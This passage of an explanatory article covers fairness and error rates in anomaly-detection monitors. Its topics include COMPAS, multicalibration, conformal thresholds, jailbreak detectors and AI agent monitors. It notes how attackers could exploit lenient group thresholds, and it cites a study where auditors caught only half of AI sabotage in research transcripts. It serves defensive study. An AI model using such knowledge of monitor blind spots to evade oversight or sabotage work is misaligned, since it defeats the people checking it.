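Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both claims were true. In the disputed Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in base rates would have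 made the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They required that a score of 20% mean a 20% risk in every group, that harmless people have the same average score in every group, and that people who misbehave do too. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

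The reason takes two lines. Let $u$ be the average score of those who misbehave and $v$ the average score of the harmless. If scores match real risks, a group's average score equals its base rate, so $pu + (1-p)v = p$, and therefore

$$v = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-u).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect ($u = 1$ and $v = 0$). This holds however the scores were produced, so it applies equally to human judges.

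Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This is less restrictive when misbehaviour is rare, because they measure closeness by subtraction. Base rates of 0.1% and 1% count as nearly equal because they differ by less than one percentage point, but the tenfold gap in wrong flags remains.

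### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

The main reply to these results is that none of the three goals is worth pursuing for its own sake. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with the same risk alike. The threshold then follows from the costs of the two errors. If $c_{\text{wrong}}$ is the cost of a wrong flag, $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a miss and correct decisions cost nothing, it pays to flag a case whose risk $r$ satisfies

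$$r \ge \frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{wrong}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a wrong flag, the threshold is a risk of 1%.

Under this rule, error rates will usually differ between groups even if the monitor judges everyone's risk correctly. For example, a monitor might apply a threshold of 10% to two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 900 people have a 1% risk and 100 have a 20% risk. In the second, 990 have a 1% risk and ten have a 20% risk. The monitor flags everyone with a 20% risk, so its precision is 20% in both groups. But the false-positive rate is about 8% in the first group and 0.8% in the second, and the detection rate is 69% in the first and 17% in the second. To equalise these two rates across the groups, the operator would have to flag some people with a 1% risk or clear some with a 20% risk.

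This is a strong argument about risk scores, but an anomaly score isn't one, because the same score can indicate very different risks in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of COMPAS, which ignored gender when it scored defendants. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a single cut-off treated women as riskier than they were. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's own principle, a monitor with this fault needs to correct for group.

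They also accept that groups may need different thresholds if an error harms one group more than another, and they warn that accurate averages can conceal discrimination. For example, a bank that judged applicants only by neighbourhood could have scores that match real default rates, yet turn away creditworthy people because of where they live.

The rule also depends on accurate labels. A model trained on arrests, for example, will overstate the risk of a group that the police arrest more often for the same offence.

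### What separate thresholds cost

The two-group example from the beginning shows the drawbacks a correction can have. Harmless members score 0 on average in the majority and 1.5 in the minority. Suppose that misbehaviour is equally common in both groups and scores 3 on average in each, with the same standard deviation of 1. The table compares a single threshold with two alternatives. One gives each group a false-positive rate of 1%. The other sets the minority's threshold at the score where its members are as likely to be misbehaving as majority members who score 2.33.

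| Rule | Thresholds (majority, minority) | False-positive rate, majority | False-positive rate, minority | Detection, majority | Detection, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 2.65, 2.65 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 64% | 64% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 2.33, 3.83 | 1% | 1% | 75% | 20% |
| Equal risk | 2.33, 3.91 | 1% | 0.8% | 75% | 18% |

Separate thresholds cut the share of harmless minority members who are wrongly flagged from 12.5% to 1%, but the monitor then misses four fifths of the misbehaviour in that group. To catch 75% of it, the operator would have to lower that group's threshold to 2.33 and wrongly flag 20% of its harmless members.

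The problem here arises because the monitor is worse at telling harmless from harmful behaviour in the minority, where the two lie 1.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3. The impossibility results don't explain it, since the base rates are equal. With a more lenient threshold, the group may exchange one harm for another, as Sabadin and colleagues warned about hate speech. Attackers could also exploit the leniency, for example by writing in Swahili if the monitor allowed more unusual text in that language.

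In this example the cost rule and the goal of equal false-positive rates lead to nearly the same thresholds, but the thresholds diverge when base rates differ. If misbehaviour were ten times as common in the minority, the cost rule would put the minority's threshold at about 2.4 and flag 19% of its harmless members. Whether that is acceptable cannot be settled mathematically. Supporters of the rule would say that the extra flags prevent more harm than they cause. An honest person in the group could answer that she is more likely to be flagged because of what others did, much as honest older bank applicants are when criminals impersonate people their age.

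Tightening a threshold can make a monitor miss more misbehaviour even when there are no group differences to consider. When Feng and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate of their guard model with perplexity from 1% to 0.5%, its average detection rate for new kinds of misbehaviour fell from 43% to 36%.

### Comparing each case with its own context

A better score can avoid much of this loss. *Contextual anomaly detection* separates measurements that describe the setting, such as the language or the task, from measurements of what the person or agent did. If $x$ is a measurement of conduct, and harmless cases in context $c$ have an average of $\mu_c$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, the score is

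$$z = \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

If misbehaviour lies about three standard deviations above the harmless average in every context, a single threshold of 2.33 standard deviations above that average gives both groups a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%.

That assumption is essential, and subtracting 1.5 from the minority's old scores would not make it true. Harmless members would then average 0 and misbehaving ones 1.5, so a threshold of 2.33 would still catch only 20% of the misbehaviour. The monitor needs a new measurement that separates the two better than the old score did. For example, a count of opened files barely distinguishes an engineer who makes backups from one who uses the backups to steal data, because both open thousands of files. Comparing the files each engineer opened with the files the backup job needed might separate them clearly.

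Researchers have long known that a detector that ignores context can flag harmless cases just because they are rare. *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data* (2016) gives the example of a search for wrongly tagged pictures, where a detector that considers each picture and its tags together will flag pictures with rare themes even if their tags are correct. *Out of Context* (2026) makes the same criticism of current detectors trained only on normal data, which rely on conditions staying as they were in training. A clear example is the weather tool that made LumiMAS flag most harmless runs.

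Someone still has to choose the context, and *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) points out that the right one is usually unknown in advance and that different anomalies may show up only in different contexts. A very broad context groups backup engineers with accountants, while a very narrow one contains too few harmless cases to estimate an average, so any misbehaviour in the group has a large effect on the result. If users can choose their own context, for example by stating a job title, attackers can use that choice to make their conduct look ordinary.

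### Detectors designed to be fair

Some researchers build fairness into the detector itself. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) modified the local outlier factor detector and reported much fairer results with a small loss of quality. But as Shekhar and colleagues objected, the method needs data on a person's group whenever it makes a decision.

The FairOD detector uses group membership only during training. It is an autoencoder trained to reduce its reconstruction error, the correlation between anomaly scores and group membership, and any difference from how an ordinary autoencoder would rank the members within each group. Across six datasets, including tweets labelled by dialect, it flagged nearly equal shares of both groups.

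The ranking term is meant to prevent what the paper calls "laziness", where a detector achieves equal flag rates by flagging the true outliers in one group and people chosen at random in the other. Keeping the original ranking prevents this only if the original detector ranked people well within each group, which nobody can check without labels. Training also aims for equal flag rates but doesn't guarantee them, because scores and groups can have zero correlation without being independent.

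Equal flag rates are a questionable goal when groups have different base rates of misbehaviour. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% in one group and 1% in another, and a monitor flags 1% of each group and catches 80% of the misbehaviour in each. Then 8% of its flags are correct in the first group and 80% in the second, and harmless members of the first group are wrongly flagged more than four times as often.

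Ding and colleagues lowered one group's base rate by deleting true outliers from it. All four detectors they tested, including FairOD, became less precise for that group. FairOD's false-positive rate for a group also rose, and its precision fell, when some members had disguised their membership and altered related details.

FairOD can handle several attributes, such as race and gender, but it balances each one separately, so it could still flag Black women too often. De Zwart similarly warned that Smart Check might be unfair to migrant women. Shekhar and colleagues avoided training FairOD on every combination of attributes because many of the resulting groups would be too small.

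### Multicalibration

A risk score is *multicalibrated* if it is accurate in every one of a long list of groups, which may overlap. For each group $G$ on the list and each score $v$, the share of cases that are misbehaviour must be within a small tolerance $\alpha$ of $v$:

$$\left|\Pr(\text{misbehaviour} \mid \text{score} = v,\ G) - v\right| \le \alpha.$$

An algorithm can produce such a score by repeatedly finding a group and a range of scores where the predictions are wrong on average and correcting them, until it finds no more large errors. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, proved that such a score exists for any collection of large groups and need not be much more complicated than the descriptions of the groups.

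In the two-group example, multicalibration would lower the minority's risk estimates until a given estimate meant the same risk in both groups. Applying one threshold to those estimates would then produce the "equal risk" row of the table, including its low detection rate, because multicalibration corrects the estimates but does not by itself make misbehaviour easier to recognise. It also can't equalise false-positive rates when base rates differ.

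The guarantee covers only groups that are on the list and large enough, and it requires reliable labels for both harmless and harmful cases. When misbehaviour is rare, this takes many labels. To check that a score of 1% means a risk between 0.5% and 1.5%, an operator needs about 1,500 labelled cases with that score from each group. The labels go out of date when behaviour changes.

Multicalibration works at scale where labels are plentiful. *MCGrad* (2025) reports live tests on 27 models in production. On 24 of them, multicalibration significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one correction curve for everybody. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to a task closer to AI monitoring, in which a language model judges whether replies to users are unsafe. The groups are topics that an algorithm finds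 in the users' requests.

### Conformal thresholds within groups

Operators seldom have enough labelled misbehaviour to estimate risks, but many can collect harmless cases. *Conformal prediction* turns these into a threshold with a known false-positive rate. The operator scores $n$ harmless cases that the monitor hasn't trained on. For a new case $x$ with score $s(x)$, the conformal p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless cases with a score of at least } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

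The monitor flags the case if $p(x) \le \alpha$. A harmless case then has probability at most $\alpha$ of being flagged, however crude the score is. This holds if the new harmless case is *exchangeable* with the collected ones, meaning roughly that it could have been any one of them.

To give each group the same protection, the operator repeats this for each group, using only that group's harmless cases. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves exact guarantees for groups that don't overlap, with each threshold depending only on its own group's data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups. *GridAnchor* (2026) applies separate thresholds to AI agents that run an energy system. It sorts the claims in the agents' messages into six types, such as those about demand or voltage, and compares each claim with past correct claims of the same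 type.

Small groups are again a problem, because the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of harmless cases from the group. A false-positive target of 1% therefore requires at least 99 cases, and a target of 0.1% requires 999. With fewer, the monitor can never flag anybody in the group. The guarantee also holds only on average over the harmless samples the operator might have drawn. With a target of 1% and exactly 99 cases, the group's real false-positive rate will be about 3% or more for one sample in twenty.

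Conformal thresholds don't guarantee any level of detection. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 legitimate emails to set thresholds for language models that detect phishing and spam, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% with an ordinary threshold to 0.8%, and detection fell from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, the false-positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but detection fell from 89% to 56%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so the next stricter cut-off was much stricter than the target required. Averaging three varied answers per email produced finer scores and better results.

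Coarse risk scores can prevent a monitor from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failures in AI agents, limited false alarms to 10% of successful tasks. In 25 of 48 test runs, the monitor raised no alarms because more than 10% of successful tasks had reached its highest risk level, so raising alarms at that level would have exceeded the limit.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

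The guarantee that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$ no longer holds when harmless behaviour changes. If the probability of any event changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the false-positive rate can be as high as $\alpha + \varepsilon$. With a target of 1%, a shift of 0.05 allows a false-positive rate of up to 6%.

From the first day of use, a monitor can receive harmless inputs that differ from those used to set its threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of these prompts, depending on the language model. With only 200 instructions to set the threshold, chance could explain a rate of up to about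 9%, but not 27%.

Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the detector then caught 57% of jailbreaks on one model, Llama 2, down from 97%. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, no detector based on internal activity caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although some had AUROCs above 0.95. Much of the earlier detection rate had depended on a threshold that also flagged ordinary users.

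Sorting cases by task does not always prevent false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a filter that looks for hidden instructions spreading between AI agents by checking whether an agent's reply copies text from its source. At the default threshold, the filter flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements, but it flagged 37 of 48 quotations by one model and all 48 by another, even though the user had asked for them. Xiao then raised the threshold until the filter flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each model. On 192 new replies of the same four kinds, with differently worded requests and differently formatted sources, it flagged 15 from one model and 69 from the other.

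Tasks of each kind evidently varied more than the calibration examples did. Requests with the same template also resemble each other, so 192 replies to requests built from 24 templates contain much less information than 192 replies to unrelated requests.

Repeated checks can also push the false-alarm rate above its target. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, had a target of 5%. When the builders set thresholds for single time windows, the monitor wrongly escalated an average of 9.8% of windows for machines that ran until they failed. Setting thresholds on whole runs lowered the average to between 2% and 3.4%. *E-valuator* (2025) similarly limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in an agent's run, so the operator can check after every step without exceeding that limit.

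*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how an operator who cares more about precision can limit the share of flags that are false. The standard method sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ cases and finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $q \times i/m$, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false flags. It then flags the $i$ cases with the smallest p-values. If a batch of 10,000 cases contains a single attack and half the flags may be false, the attack needs a p-value of at most 1 in 20,000. That requires nearly 20,000 harmless examples, more than many small groups will ever supply.

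### When nobody records the group

Most of these methods assume that the operator knows who belongs to which group. An AI company rarely knows its users' race, disability or first language, and the law may forbid it to act on them. Shekhar and colleagues note that using a protected attribute when making a decision is unlawful in many settings, such as employment. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, US courts treat government decisions based on race or gender as suspect but allow some for a compelling reason. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores to use gender because this made them more accurate.

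Deleting the attribute doesn't solve the problem. Smart Check flagged foreigners more often even though nationality wasn't one of its inputs. An operator may be able to use the attribute in testing or training but not in decisions, as FairOD does, or ask a sample of volunteers to disclose it.

Guessing the attribute is riskier. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested whether language models could improve a common method of estimating race from a person's name and neighbourhood. Adding the models' answers gave better predictions for individuals than a recalibrated version of the method, but estimates of the gap between groups remained more biased than with the original version. More accurate guesses of users' race could therefore still produce a less accurate measure of whether a monitor treats racial groups equally. Kandinsky conformal prediction can use probabilities of group membership instead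 of a single guess, but those probabilities have to be accurate.

Setting thresholds by type of task is often a good substitute for setting them by group. A monitor can usually observe the language of a request, the tools an agent uses or the kind of document it is reading, and nobody has to disclose anything personal. These features may also be closer to the cause of the false alarms. Text detectors flag predictable writing whoever wrote it, so a separate threshold for short essays in simple English might help both native and non-native writers. But a group can still be wrongly flagged more often than others within every type of task, and only testing with people from that group would reveal it.

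### A cheap first check and a better second one

Staged review partly eases the trade-off between detection and false alarms. In the two-group example, the operator could give the minority a first threshold of 2.33, which catches 75% of misbehaviour but flags 20% of harmless cases. If a second check clears 95% of the flagged harmless cases and keeps 90% of the flagged misbehaviour, the final false-positive rate is 1% and the detection rate is 67%. A single threshold of 3.83 gives the same false-positive rate but detects only 20% of misbehaviour.

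The second check has to use different evidence from the first, as LumiMAS's second stage can, or it will repeat the first check's mistakes. The minority also bears more of the burden, including any loss of privacy, because one in five of its harmless cases would get a second check, compared with one in a hundred of the majority's.

A monitor with several stages can also respond more severely as the evidence gets stronger. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if its conformal p-value is above 10%, send it to an analyst if the value is between 1% and 10%, and send it to a specialist if the value is between 0.5% and 1%. The system blocks the email only at 0.5% or below, and staff can reverse the block. This should block at most 0.5% of legitimate emails. That limit applies to legitimate email as a whole, so an operator who wants it to hold for each group has to calibrate the stages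 separately for each group.

### Counting wrong flags and misses

To show that a group's false-positive rate is low, an operator needs a large sample of harmless cases from that group. If the real rate is $f$ and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no flags in $n$ harmless cases is $(1-f)^n$. For $f = 0.1\%$, this falls below 5% at about 3,000 cases. An operator who sees no flags in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but after only 100 cases without a flag, can say only that it is below 3%. If one flag turns up, the operator needs about 4,700 cases to support the 0.1% claim.

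Comparing false-alarm rates between groups takes even more data. An operator needs about 23,500 harmless cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.2% and 0.1%. Three thousand messages from 30 people also provide much less information than one message from each of 3,000 people, because a monitor tends to make the same mistake about the same person.

If auditors test 100 fairly treated groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will look unfairly treated by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a method that limits the share of these false alarms among the groups it flags. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes one that lets auditors choose new groups and stop testing whenever they like without invalidating the result, which suits a company that learns of neglected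 groups from complaints.

The test cases should also be comparable across groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) put the names of seven groups into the same 421 sentence templates and ran them through four hate-speech classifiers. Apparent gaps in false positives came from the mix of sentences in the benchmark, but two of the classifiers did miss more hate against women, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Templates don't capture how people in a group write, so samples of real use are still needed alongside them.

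None of this measures misses, because they are among the cases nobody looked at. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 350 records that a language model had labelled, drawn at random from both the flagged and the unflagged, and found 8 false positives and 62 misses. Reviewers who checked only the flagged records would have concluded that the model was fairly accurate. After the researchers added a rule that caught more cases, there were 12 false positives and 28 misses, so further checks had to cover both flagged and unflagged records.

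Misses are much harder to find when misbehaviour is very rare. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor caught 90 of 100 bad ones and left about 990,000 sessions unflagged, ten of them bad. A reviewer who checked 3,000 unflagged sessions at random would almost certainly find nothing. That result would show only that the monitor missed fewer than about 990 bad sessions, so its detection rate could still be as low as 8%. To show that it missed no more than ten, the reviewer would have to check nearly 300,000.

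An operator can learn more about missed misbehaviour from the same effort by checking unflagged cases more often when their scores are close to the threshold. If reviewers check one in ten of these and one in 1,000 of the rest, each miss they find near the threshold counts as ten in the estimate, and each miss among the rest counts as 1,000. Planted attacks provide a second measure, but only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant. Both methods depend on reviewers who can recognise misbehaviour. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors with 90 minutes per transcript caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly suspected 31% of the honest work.
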